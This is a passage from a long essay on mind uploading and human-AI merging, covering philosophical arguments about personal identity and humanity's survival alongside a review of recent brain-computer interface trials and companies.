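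The closest-continuer view avoids that result, but makes survival depend on events elsewhere. On this view, a person survives if technicians destroy their brain and start one copy, but dies if a colleague in another building starts a second copy at the same moment, even though the first copy is no different. Chalmers notes that some will find this dependence on outside facts unacceptable.

He uses a man called Dave to present an argument for pessimism about destructive scanning and another for optimism. In the pessimistic argument, a scanner copies Dave without harming him. There is now BioDave, who has the original brain, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer. It is natural to think that BioDave is Dave, and so keeps his house and friends, while DigiDave is a copy. DigiDave would have been just the same if the scanner had destroyed the brain. It is hard to see how BioDave's death could turn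 DigiDave into Dave, so destructive scanning must kill Dave and create a sort of digital twin.

In Chalmers's optimistic argument, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain every month with silicon that works in the same way. After 100 months, nothing biological remains of his brain. Dave seems to be the same person from each month to the next, and if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*, so Dave survives the whole series. Anyone who denies this must say that one of the monthly operations killed him or, if the surgeons had replaced one neuron at a time, that replacing a single neuron did. Chalmers then speeds up the process from months to hours, minutes and seconds. At the limit, the surgeons replace the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading, and it isn't obvious why the last increase in speed should be fatal.

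These arguments can't both be right. Chalmers thinks an optimist should treat a scan that spares the brain as a kind of division, in which Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave without being strictly identical to either. He thinks a pessimist should say that the intermediate stages of gradual replacement matter, because each partly artificial Dave survives as the next, whereas instant replacement has no such stages. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before a destructive scan. He is reasonably confident that he would survive gradual replacement, and would be happy to have it if the alternative was an increasingly slow biological life.

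His best case for the gradual route is a patient who stays awake throughout. No single replacement interrupts the patient's stream of consciousness, so it continues from start to finish, and it is uncomfortable to say that a different person emerges at the end. But people survive general anaesthesia, so an unbroken stream can't be necessary for survival, and losing consciousness during a destructive scan is not in itself a reason to think the patient would not survive.

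Gradual replacement also yields a single survivor only because the surgeons discard the neurons they remove. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes asked what would happen if someone saved the planks of a ship as carpenters replaced them, then built a second ship out of the old planks. If Dave's surgeons kept every neuron they removed and later put them back together in working order, there would be two Daves, one of them made entirely from the original brain.

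### Schneider's warning and Parfit's answer

The philosopher Susan Schneider has argued, most fully in her book *Artificial You* (2019), that merging with AI could be suicide. She rejects the idea, popular among advocates of uploading such as Kurzweil, that a person is a pattern of information. Because a pattern, unlike a person, can be in two places at once, having someone's pattern is not enough to be that person. An advocate could add that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time, but a scanned mind doesn't, since its pattern appears in a computer while the brain is still lying on the table.

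Schneider's argument also applies to enhancement. If a person is a pattern, changing the pattern enough ends the person, but the theory doesn't specify how much is enough. Someone buying a series of implants could pass that point without knowing it. If chips don't support consciousness, the buyer would also gradually lose conscious experience.

Schneider's argument shows that advocates of merging are recommending an irreversible procedure based on a theory that can't account for two copies. It doesn't show that merging is fatal. On the psychological view it often isn't, and Schneider recommends humility about which view is correct. Whether the gamble is sensible depends on what the patient has to lose. A destructive scan with an even chance of survival might appeal to someone with a week to live, but a healthy thirty-year-old would be risking perhaps fifty good years. If competition with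 pure AI forced people to merge quickly, most of those deciding would be in the thirty-year-old's position.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers a way to stop worrying about which copy is the original. Parfit imagined surgeons dividing a brain and putting each half into a new body, so that both resulting people remember the original's life. The original can't be identical to both, and picking one would be arbitrary. Yet if only one half had survived the operation, the patient would have survived with it, and it seems odd that the patient should die because the other half survived too. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, which he called relation R, rather than identity. Relation R can hold between one person now and two people later. *Algorithmic Idealism II* (2025) points out that someone who accepted this might fear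 death less.

Parfit would accept any reliable cause of psychological continuity, so the transfer to a computer need not be an obstacle, provided that the upload is conscious. On his view, a destructive scan would give the patient nearly everything worth having in ordinary survival. The patient could stop asking "Will it be me?" once they knew how much of their psychology would carry over.

Parfit's view is hardest to accept in a case he described himself. A scanner sends a replica of someone to Mars but damages the original's heart, and the original learns that he will die within days. Parfit thought this was about as good as ordinary survival, since the replica will carry on the original's life. Most people in that position would probably not feel reassured. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* cites some writers who locate identity mainly in memories, which could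 make it permissible in some contexts to delete a copy as long as its memories persist. By that reasoning, the dying man loses only a few days of memories, about as much as a bad concussion might erase. Readers who feel that this leaves something out have a reason to doubt either Parfit's conclusion or their own reaction.

Parfit's view also leaves practical problems. Chalmers asks whether DigiDave would have the same rights as BioDave if Dave survived as both. They could hardly each own all of Dave's house. Someone who regards an upload as a continuation of themselves also has more to fear from what happens to it. The same survey raises the possibility of an upload running on an operating system controlled by somebody who doesn't have its interests in mind.

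### Five hundred upgrades

A person could enhance their existing mind without being scanned or copied. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to hold that someone would survive even a complete overhaul of their mental architecture, if it happened one component at a time and each stage was psychologically continuous with the one before. But this might guarantee little. Parfit's relation R has two parts: connectedness, which consists of direct psychological links such as memories and intentions, and continuity, which requires only overlapping chains of strong connectedness. The person at the end of the overhaul could therefore be continuous with the original but have few or no direct links to them.

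*Connectedness* is a matter of degree and consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having the same belief, attachment or trait. *Continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Parfit suggested that connectedness is strong if at least half the usual number of direct links hold from one day to the next. Continuity can therefore hold across a whole life even if the person at the end has almost nothing in common with the person at the start.

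Suppose that each upgrade preserves 99 per cent of a person's existing psychological connections, and that old connections are as likely to survive as new ones. After *n* upgrades, the fraction of the original connections remaining is 0.99ⁿ. This falls just below a half after 69 upgrades, to about 37 per cent after 100, and to about 0.7 per cent after 500. Someone who began with 10,000 connections would then have about 66 of them left. Yet each upgrade preserves far more connections than Parfit requires, and continuity is unbroken.

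With one upgrade a week, this would take less than ten years. People also lose connections as they age, though much more slowly. If they lost 1 per cent a year, a ninety-year-old would still have about half the connections they had at twenty. Someone upgraded weekly would reach the same point in about sixteen months.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each upgrade preserved 99.9 per cent of the connections, about 61 per cent would remain after 500 upgrades. If the person shielded a tenth of their connections from every upgrade and let the rest decay at the original rate, they would keep about 10.6 per cent. Connections also differ in importance, so the final 0.7 per cent might include someone's love for their children or only trivial tastes and memories.

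If connectedness is what matters, a person's reason to want such a future for themselves must weaken as the connections are lost. After 500 upgrades, it might resemble the interest people take in a distant relative. Growing up also transforms people, but children can see what kind of life lies ahead by looking at the adults around them, while nobody has an example of life after 500 upgrades.

The upgraded person would probably be glad to have upgraded, just as converts to a cult are often glad they joined, but this is poor evidence because the upgrades would also have shaped the standards by which that person judged them. Better evidence would be whether the original person, told in detail what was coming, would have agreed to the whole series. Agreeing to each upgrade separately is different, because a 1 per cent loss may always seem acceptable in exchange for the next improvement, and a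 person can accept it 500 times without ever having chosen the total.

Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who tries to guard against this. He will inherit large estates in a few years and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise to refuse if he later asks her to. He regards his ideals as essential to who he is. Someone facing a long series of upgrades could likewise decide which attachments and principles no upgrade may change, and entrust that decision to someone else. They would then have a much better reason to want the result, though competition might make those attachments and principles hard to keep, as Moravec's account of streamlined uploads suggests.

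### What intuitions about cases can establish

Most of these arguments rely at some point on people's intuitions about an imaginary operation. Some conclusions are secure without them. For example, the logic of identity rules out one person being identical to two different people, regardless of anyone's intuitions about DigiDave. The cases also show what a theory implies, such as that a copy in another building can cause a person's death. Supporters can accept that implication, but they can no longer claim that the theory simply matches common sense.

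Intuitions are much weaker evidence about which physical systems are conscious. In his 1995 paper, Chalmers discussed Block's suggestion that the population of China, if suitably arranged, could reproduce the functional organisation of a brain. Most people find it absurd that this would create a conscious mind, but Chalmers points out that it seems just as strange that a hundred billion neurons should do so, and they do. The same caution should apply to his own argument, since Joe may seem impossible only because nobody has met anyone like him.

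Reactions to cases about identity also depend on how the story is told. In 1970 the philosopher Bernard Williams described two people who appear to swap bodies when a machine exchanges their memories and characters. If one of the bodies will later be tortured, most readers want it to be the one they left behind. Williams then retold half of the story as a case in which someone will torture you tomorrow, but will first replace your memories with another person's. Most readers still fear the torture, although it will happen to the body they were just willing to abandon. At least one of these reactions must be wrong, but neither feels wrong at the time. Professional philosophers are also divided about uploading.

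Chalmers expects the doubts to fade once people have friends and relatives who have gone through gradual replacement and seem unchanged. He is probably right that they would, and people's agreement might even be enough to settle the question of identity. If Parfit is right that identity involves no deeper fact beyond physical and psychological connections, then once everyone knows what those connections are, whether to call the upload "Dave" is largely a matter of convention. But if the upload felt nothing, agreeing that it was Dave would not make it conscious.

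## Arguments over whether merged descendants would be humanity's survival

Even if Dave and everyone else who uploads survive, humanity might not. The survival of humanity is different from the survival of individual people. Nearly everyone alive today will be dead by 2140, but nobody calls that the end of humanity, because their descendants will have taken their place. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns describes the opposite case, in which a catastrophe leaves one man and one woman who can feed themselves and have children but can never rebuild the population. Two people have survived, and so has the species for the time being, but she thinks humanity is over.

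Merging raises the same problem on a much larger scale. If all eight billion people uploaded themselves, and every upload was the same person as before, nobody would have died, but no member of *Homo sapiens* would be left. Whether humanity had survived would depend on whether "humanity" means those people or the species.

### Five criteria

There are at least five possible criteria for humanity's survival. Under *species membership*, humanity survives as long as *Homo sapiens* has living members. *Unbroken descent* requires only that each generation come from the one before, however different the last is from the first. *Psychological continuity* applies the test that some philosophers use for Dave to a whole population, so chains of memory, intention and character must link the later population to particular people alive now. *Continuity of values and culture* concerns what people do and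 care about, such as science, music, friendship and moral argument. *Endorsement* depends on whether the people who came before would accept their successors if they knew what those successors would be like.

Psychological continuity can't be a necessary condition, since it would exclude our own great-great-grandchildren, who won't remember being us. At most it is one way of carrying humanity on, and ordinary reproduction is another. Endorsement would include too much, because people can endorse almost anything, and choosing an heir doesn't make that heir a descendant.

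### When one species turns into another

The dodo died out in the seventeenth century and left no descendants. Biologists distinguish this from *pseudoextinction*, in which a species disappears by changing into another one. Taxonomists list the ancient bison, *Bison antiquus*, as extinct, but the smaller modern North American bison descends from it, and the lineage never died out.

Palaeontologists decide largely by convention where one species in a lineage ends and the next begins. The usual test, whether two animals can produce fertile young, doesn't work for animals that lived ten thousand years apart. When a lineage splits, some taxonomists consider the parent species to have ended, while others consider it to continue alongside the new branch. Biologists who classify by ancestry alone count birds as dinosaurs, so by their classification dinosaurs never entirely died out.

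If everyone's descendants gradually changed through genetic enhancement, the result would at worst be pseudoextinction. Finneron-Burns presumes that most scholars of existential risk would not consider humanity extinct if *Homo sapiens* evolved into another species of *Homo*, or think the change particularly bad. This helps the merger position because it suggests that a species can end without the kind of loss people fear.

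The bison are a poor precedent for the other routes, though. Children don't inherit implants, so a hybrid's children would be born ordinary members of *Homo sapiens* and would have to merge for themselves. An upload is copied from a person, without a birth or any genes, and biologists have no category for that. People would also merge one at a time, and some never would. The species would therefore end only if everybody merged, or if the people who stayed out later died out.

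### The charge that merging is extinction

In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres described three things that "human extinction" can mean. *Terminal extinction* happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears forever. *Final extinction* happens if it disappears without leaving successors. *Normative extinction* happens if there are successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

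If gene-edited people with brain implants replaced everyone else, that would be terminal extinction but not final extinction, because humanity would have successors. The same would be true if an AI killed everyone and then only made paperclips, but that would also be normative extinction, because the successor would be worthless. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, concluded that the statement "I oppose human extinction" is meaningless until the speaker explains it. One speaker may want to preserve the species, while another may want to replace it with something better.

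In 2026 Torres accused Altman of wanting humanity to be replaced. *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, published in Truthdig, starts from Altman's claim in "The Merge" that two species can't both be dominant. Torres argues that a superintelligence can't become a biological human, so people and AI can form one team only if people become digital. But digital people would be a different species, the same kind of thing as the AI. Torres concludes that Altman is proposing that humanity avoid extinction by going extinct. Torres compares him to a surgeon who recommends a painful operation as the only way to ensure that the patient dies young, and calls his view "pro-extinctionist".

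Altman could object that his essay also counted electrodes and friendships with chatbots as merging. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) reports that on 1 May Altman said OpenAI aimed to build tools to "augment and elevate people", rather than entities to replace them. But he said in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded to the cloud, and two years later he signed up with Nectome, a company that hoped to preserve brains for that purpose. The charge therefore fits something he has said he wants, but not everything he calls a merge.

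Universal uploading would be terminal extinction but not final extinction. Whether it would also be normative extinction depends on what the uploads were like. Torres expects that they would exchange memories and personality traits so easily that they would merge into a "giant amorphous digital hive mind". Torres contrasts this with technology that enhances "humanity as humanity", and accepts pacemakers and cochlear implants. A hive mind would be a good reason to deny that humanity had survived. But uploads who kept their memories to themselves would be as separate from one another as people are now, so the objection is to what uploads might do later rather than to uploading itself.

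Torres's own account of why extinction is bad limits the charge further. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes the process of *Going Extinct* from the resulting state of *Being Extinct*. Some philosophers think the state is bad in itself because of everything it would prevent. Torres holds, with some qualifications, that extinction is bad only if the process causes suffering or cuts lives short. If everyone freely chose to upload and survived the procedure, this view would give Torres no reason to regret the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*. If the procedure killed them, it would be the largest mass death in history, and none of the dead would have knowingly chosen to die. How bad the transition would be therefore depends heavily on whether individuals survive it, even though their survival doesn't settle whether humanity survives.

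The charge is strongest when it concerns people who refuse to merge or never get the chance. Torres doubts that the billionaires who control the technology would share it, and says that Altman expects everyone left out to be enslaved. But Altman said that *without* a merge, either people would enslave the AI or it would enslave them. He didn't say what would happen to people left out of a merge, which is a serious gap.

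### Intelligent life and its potential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes a much broader view of what has to survive. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. The definition does not mention *Homo sapiens*. In a later paper, which Finneron-Burns quotes, he wrote that there is no reason to suppose the biological concept of a species matches what we have reason to value. If people changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with present-day humans, this need not be a catastrophe.

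Bostrom has also suggested that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. If so, a Terran victory that kept everyone safe, content and unchanged forever could count as one, while uploading everyone would not necessarily do so.

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, argued from the individual's point of view that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people now living. By a posthuman he means someone whose health, intellect or capacity for emotion greatly exceeds what present-day humans could reach without new technology. A woman who was still fit and working at 170 would qualify, even if she was otherwise an ordinary member of *Homo sapiens*. Torres uses "posthuman" for a successor species, so someone could accept Bostrom's argument for a very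 long and healthy life without accepting what Torres calls extinction.

Bostrom asks readers to imagine the change happening to them. At first a bad knee heals, difficult books start to make sense, and they give up four hours of television a day to play the saxophone in a jazz band. By their 170th birthday they have invented new art forms and listen to music that is to Mozart "what Mozart is to bad Muzak". They talk to their friends in a language that grew out of English and can express thoughts nobody has now. Bostrom compares this to growing up, which nobody regards as a misfortune.

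He lists seven conditions that would make it most plausible that the same person was there throughout:

- The changes add to the person's abilities without sacrificing old ones.
- They happen gradually.
- The person freely and competently chooses each step.
- The new abilities leave room to go on using the old ones from time to time.
- The person keeps their old memories and many of their basic desires.
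- They keep many of their relationships.
- The transformation fits their understanding of their own life.

He doesn't insist on all seven, and he thinks it would be wrong to hold enhancement to a stricter standard than emigration, a new career or a religious conversion.

Bostrom concedes that some people have commitments that count against becoming posthuman. His example is Mr Bloggs, who is devoted to his wife and would never go against her deepest wishes, one of which is that he not do so. Bostrom calls this a special case, but it might not be unusual if a large part of the population were Terrans, since many would-be posthumans would then have a Terran spouse or mother.

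The essay sets aside cost, risk and the effects on society, and considers what would be good for individuals. The definition of existential risk concerns intelligent life in general, so neither addresses what happens to humankind as a group. If ten thousand people became flourishing posthumans and filled the galaxy with their descendants while everyone else gradually died out, the outcome could be good by the essay's standard and not count as an existential catastrophe under the definition.

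### What people might lose

In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, which would raise human abilities far beyond their present potential. He bases his argument on what he calls species-relativism, the view that experiences and ways of life that one species rightly values may have no value for another.

*The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), an essay on the book's opening chapters, reconstructs their argument against radical enhancement. The argument is that people should promote what they value, but radical enhancement may create beings of another species, who may not share those values. Enhancement may therefore create lives that lack value for humans, so humans should not pursue it.

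Agar's conclusion is much firmer than the premises, which are only about what *may* happen. Agar fills the gap with the precautionary principle, and expects defenders of radical enhancement to show that they can avoid the bad outcomes. The essay replies, following the philosopher Neil Manson, that this principle is only a template until somebody specifies how bad the outcome must be, how strong the evidence must be, and what people should do about it. The principle is also little help when every option may end badly. Agar compares radical enhancement with carrying on roughly as we are, but Musk and Altman compare it with being outclassed by pure AI. Precaution would count at least as strongly against building pure AI.

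Agar defines a species as a group whose members can normally reproduce with one another and want to. In her *Book review* (2010), Bronstein notes that this definition might become obsolete if most reproduction took place in a petri dish. She suggests instead defining a species as a group engaged in "a common act of social reproduction", by which she means more than breeding. Under her definition, hybrids and unmerged people who brought up children together might still belong to one species, whatever their biology.

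Agar's more worrying claim is that we have no evidence that posthumans would share our values. Bronstein agrees, noting that chimpanzees are our close relatives, yet few humans take great joy in picking lice out of each other's hair or eating ants off a stick. But nobody chose how humans and chimpanzees diverged over millions of years, whereas a person having upgrades could try to keep particular tastes and attachments, so the comparison best fits people who upgrade without deciding what to keep.

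Whether such losses would matter depends on why humanity's survival matters. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2020) contrasts two answers. One is that we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that the right response to that value is to sustain humanity.

If only happy lives matter, pure AI could do as well as uploads, or better if its happiness took fewer resources to produce. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued on similar grounds that humanity should engineer its own extinction to free resources for artificial beings with better lives. Someone who values humanity for its own sake can refuse this trade, just as someone who values the Great Sphinx would not swap it for a larger and better-preserved statue.

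But Frick's view could include merged descendants. According to Finneron-Burns, he finds humanity's value in its capacities for language, reason, morality, art and science, and in its sense of history. A faithful upload would have all of these. Frick also imagines successive human generations that each start from scratch, unaware that any earlier ones existed. The species survives, but he thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" does not. Uploads who remembered their history would in this respect be better heirs than biological humans who had forgotten it.

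The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whom Torres quotes, thinks there is a "conservative dimension of valuing", because people who value something want it to last. If humans disappeared, so would singing, dancing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes. Scheffler also argues that many people would become despondent and lose interest in what they now care about if they knew extinction was imminent.

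This raises the question of whether people would react the same way to news that uploads were going to replace them. A cancer researcher might see little point in a forty-year project if nobody was going to have a body, while a composer might happily carry on if the uploads would still listen to music. Handfield's *A good exit* similarly argues that the main reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. On that view, people could reasonably disagree about the same successors, depending on what they hoped the successors would carry on.

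### Five possible populations

The criteria give different results for the populations that might follow us. The table assumes that uploads are conscious and that the psychological view of personal identity is correct.

| Population | Species membership | Unbroken descent | Psychological continuity with living people | Values and culture | Endorsement by those who came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
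| Gene-edited humans | Yes, while they can breed with unedited people | Yes | No, like all future children | Probably | Probably, from their parents |
| Hybrids | Yes | Yes | Yes, but direct links may weaken with upgrades | Probably, if the person stays in charge | Yes, from those who chose to merge |
| Faithful uploads | No | Only by copying | Yes | Yes | Yes, from those who chose to upload |
| Heavily modified uploads | No | Only by copying | Yes, but with few direct links | Uncertain | Only if the originals agreed to the whole series of changes |
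| Pure AI trained on human culture | No | Only in the sense that people built it | No | Has the knowledge, but may not share the values | From Cosmists |

Using species membership as the criterion gives a strange result for hybrids, because it depends on what a mind runs on and not on what the mind is like. De Garis's baby with the grain of sand would have ordinary human DNA and could grow up to have children, so it would count as human even though its neurons did almost none of the processing. A faithful upload of the baby's grandmother would not count, even though it still told the same stories about the war.

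Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, and concludes that humanity would end if uploads replaced humans, whatever the uploads could do. She draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who distinguished what matters from the point of view of the universe from what matters to us. Who writes symphonies may not matter from the universe's point of view, but people feel a kinship with their own kind and want humans to write them.

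This is a respectable reason, and it doesn't depend on bodies being magical. But people also feel kinship with particular individuals, and many would probably feel closer to an uploaded grandmother than to a biological stranger in the year 5000. Requiring humanity to flourish creates a separate problem. If everyone's life became wretched enough, humanity would count as extinct while billions of people were still alive, and would presumably come back if conditions improved. It would be clearer to ask separately whether humanity exists and whether it is doing well.

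Values and culture are a poor basis for excluding pure AI. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and in that sense take in more of human culture than any one upload could. Knowing about a culture isn't the same as belonging to it, since a historian can know far more about Catholicism than most Catholics do without believing any of it. But engineers might one day build an AI that shares human values as well as knowing about them.

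### Keeping pure AI out

A strict criterion such as species membership excludes uploads, the merged people most likely to keep up with pure AI. A looser one includes uploads but may also include pure AI. Torres points out that if "humanity" means Earth-originating intelligent life, as Bostrom defines it, a superintelligence that killed everyone on Earth would itself be humanity, so human extinction would not have happened. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. Their definition would also cover such an AI if it had that status and counted as a descendant.

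This is a serious problem for the merger position because, if an artilect built from scratch could count as humanity, the Cosmists' plan to build one would also let humanity survive, and nobody would need to merge.

Bostrom could answer that an AI devoted to paperclips would destroy the potential of intelligent life, so its victory would still be an existential catastrophe. But this gives him no objection to a pure AI replacing humanity if that AI were conscious, wise and happy. He could add that merging is the safer way to get good successors, because they would start with human values and engineers would not have to put them in. He may well be right, but merging would then be only a precaution against building the wrong kind of successor, and there would be no special reason to count it as human survival.

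A better reply is based on where the successors came from. Hybrids and uploads, unlike pure AI, would be psychologically continuous with particular living people who had agreed to the change. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* makes a similar distinction in describing ChatGPT as a network that "exists on its own". By this criterion, an advocate of merging could accept an upload as human and still call an artilect a replacement, even if the artilect were kinder and more knowledgeable.

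The criterion can, oddly, treat two identical minds differently. Suppose a woman called Anna uploads and then improves herself for a century, while a company trains an AI that happens to end up exactly like her. Only Anna would count as part of humanity's survival. Someone who cares only about what future minds are like will think this distinction pointless, but people often make similar ones. A perfect forgery of a Rembrandt isn't a Rembrandt, and parents whose child had died would not regard an identical stranger as the same child. Scheffler's point about valuing supports these distinctions, because wanting something to last is different from wanting something just like it to exist.

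In this reply, continuity distinguishes uploads from pure AI. Consent can't be what excludes pure AI, because about half of de Garis's audiences were willing to accept it despite the risk. Continuity also doesn't depend on consent, since a person uploaded by force would be just as continuous with the original as a volunteer would. Consent affects whether uploading was an acceptable way for humanity to survive.

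Nobody can consent on behalf of their neighbours. If a tenth of humanity merged and the other nine-tenths died out, humanity would have survived only in the sense that it would survive a plague that killed nine people in ten.

Children are a harder problem. A gene-edited baby has no psychological continuity with anyone alive now, and neither would a new mind that two uploads designed together, so the criterion has to include the children of people who already count. But Moravec called his robots "mind children", and an AI company could claim it raised its model on the best of human writing. To exclude the model, a defender of the criterion would have to explain how raising a child differs from training an AI.

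Bronstein's idea of social reproduction suggests one difference. Children form their values by living with particular people, who expect them to become equals and eventually take over. Companies don't train today's models this way, but someone could raise an artificial mind that way, and it might then have a fair claim to be humanity's child. If so, the criterion would exclude the pure AI that companies now build, but not every possible pure AI.

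If unbroken continuity were enough, Anna would count as humanity's survival even after hundreds of upgrades had left her with nothing in common with any living person except her history. A defender could require more, including a substantial number of direct links to the original person and that person's agreement to the whole series of changes. Faithful uploads would easily meet these requirements, but many heavily modified ones would not, and Anna might have to turn down the upgrades that would let her compete with pure AI.

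## Trials and estimates of enhancing living brains

Nobody alive has had to decide about an upgrade like Anna's. The people who have come closest to merging with a machine are paralysed patients whose implants let them move a cursor or speak through a computer. These implants restore some abilities lost to illness or injury, but no trial has shown that one can make a healthy person more intelligent. Selecting embryos could raise a future child's expected IQ, but only by about five points with typical methods.

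### From spikes to sentences

Neurons signal to one another in spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. An electrode in the cortex can detect spikes from cells within roughly a tenth of a millimetre. What someone is trying to do is hard to infer from one cell, so surgeons implant dozens or hundreds of electrodes in an area that controls movement. A computer measures the activity at each electrode many times a second.

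A program called a decoder learns which patterns of brain activity go with which movements. To train a cursor decoder, researchers ask the patient to imagine moving a hand towards targets on a screen. The program has each target's position, so it can match the brain activity to the intended direction. Speech decoders learn in a similar way from patients who try to say sentences shown on a screen, even if nobody can understand the sounds they make.

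*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) follows a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He has 256 electrodes in the part of the cortex that controls the speech muscles. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which basic sound of English he is trying to make, and a language model then picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The computer can read the words aloud in an imitation of the voice he had before his illness.

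Over nearly two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without a researcher present. He communicated almost two million words and kept a full-time job. His carers spend about 20 minutes a day setting up the equipment, which connects to his brain by wires through the skin.

| What he was doing | Words per minute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copying sentences, making sounds | 30.6 | Over 99% of words |
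| Copying sentences, mouthing silently | 49.7 | 96.5% of words |
| Ordinary use at home | 56 | 53% of sentences entirely right at once; 92% at least mostly right, counting those he corrected |

The headline accuracy of 99 per cent therefore applies to slow copying, not to his ordinary conversation. However, he marked his own sentences strictly, counting even a missing plural as an error.

Progress has been fast. The first such decoder to work in a person who had lost their speech appeared in 2021 with a vocabulary of 50 words, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts*. In their 2024 report on the man with ALS, Card et al. noted that two earlier systems had got about a quarter of words wrong. The latest results come from one patient, and decoding may work less well in other people or with other diseases. Still, researchers have decoded gestures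 as well as speech, and in other patients. *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis* describes three people with electrodes on the surface of the brain. Researchers could reliably decode their attempted arm and face movements, and participants could make an on-screen avatar speak and gesture at the same time.

Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second, where one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The man with ALS achieved 2.9. The *publications timeline* of BrainGate, the research consortium behind his trial, lists 3.7 for a typing task in 2017, and Neuralink reported 8 for its first patient in 2024. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people achieved about five or six bits per second with a mouse but less than half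 a bit with Brainfingers, an interface that needs no surgery. The tests differ, so small gaps between these figures mean little, but the best implants seem to be in the same range as a mouse.

### Neuralink, Merge Labs and their rivals

Neuralink's first patient was Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down after an accident at a lake. In January 2024 a surgical robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex. The device reads signals about movement and sends them to an ordinary computer. If Arbaugh asks a chatbot a question, he still has to read or listen to the answer. Ashlee Vance's profile of him in *LIFE* describes the prospect as having AI "fused right into his brain", which overstates what the device does.

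In late November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a pivotal trial in people with ALS. Such late-stage trials can support an application to sell a device. More than 30 people had taken part in the company's work by then. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains investigational and that the announcement didn't include the trial's size or length. Musk had thought that people without disabilities might be using an interface by 2027, but the company is still testing whether the device is safe and useful for people with severe paralysis.

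Altman's company, Merge Labs, wants to avoid putting implants into brain tissue. It plans to connect with neurons using molecules instead of electrodes, and to send and receive information by methods such as ultrasound. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) reports that the company raised about $250 million in January from investors including OpenAI. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the company's mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence, and lists Altman as a co-founder "in a personal capacity". OpenAI will also help Merge Labs build AI models to interpret noisy signals from the brain. The January announcements describe plans and include no results in people.

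Other companies also hope to do without surgery. Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound, according to an October report (Constantin, 2026, *‘The pieces are finally in place’*). Kurzweil has become an adviser to Subsense, whose proposed interface would involve snorting nanoparticles, according to Oreskovic (2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*).

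Ultrasound is attractive because it could cover much more of the brain than electrodes. Aleph, another developer, estimates in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) that a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain, whereas ultrasound could record a million separate points throughout it. But Aleph's method tracks blood flow, which takes a second or more to rise after neurons become active. Each point would also contain many thousands of neurons. The image that Aleph published in June shows the blood vessels of a living brain in remarkable detail, but it doesn't show what the subject was thinking.

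### Restoring and enhancing

Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, define human enhancement as technology that improves someone's functioning beyond the normal level or gives them an ability that normal people lack. They also allow for a mixed category of therapeutic enhancements. This includes technology that lets a paralysed person control a computer by thought, because it is meant to restore a normal ability by using one that nobody has naturally.

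By this definition Arbaugh is already enhanced, but his enhancement does little to support the merger position, because competing with an artilect depends on how well someone thinks. The man with ALS communicates at about a third of the 160 words a minute recommended for a spoken presentation, and nothing in the trial suggests that he reasons better or remembers more than he did before his illness.

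In 2018, researchers at Wake Forest and the University of Southern California stimulated patients' hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, with patterns based on each patient's own brain activity. Recall improved by about a third. The patients already had electrodes in their brains because of epilepsy, which often damages memory, so this was closer to repair than to enhancement. The result is still one of the more promising for advocates of merging, because the device helped with a mental task instead of bypassing a damaged body.

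Healthy people mostly use headsets that record faint electrical signals through the scalp. Erler and Müller describe a headband trialled in Chinese schools, which its maker said could help pupils concentrate. Critics question how accurately such devices measure attention. Pupils might concentrate harder if they knew their teacher was watching the results, even if the headband measured nothing.

To show convincingly that a brain interface enhances people, a trial would have to find that healthy volunteers with the interface solve new problems better than similar people using the same AI through a keyboard and screen. Without that comparison, any improvement might come from the AI alone. No implant trial has shown such an advantage, and the risks of bleeding and infection make it hard to justify brain surgery on healthy people to test for one.

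### Ten bits a second

Musk's case for Neuralink depends on the claim that people think much faster than they can type. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a review in *Neuron*, calls this "the Musk illusion" and estimates that human behaviour, whatever form it takes, carries only about 10 bits of information a second.

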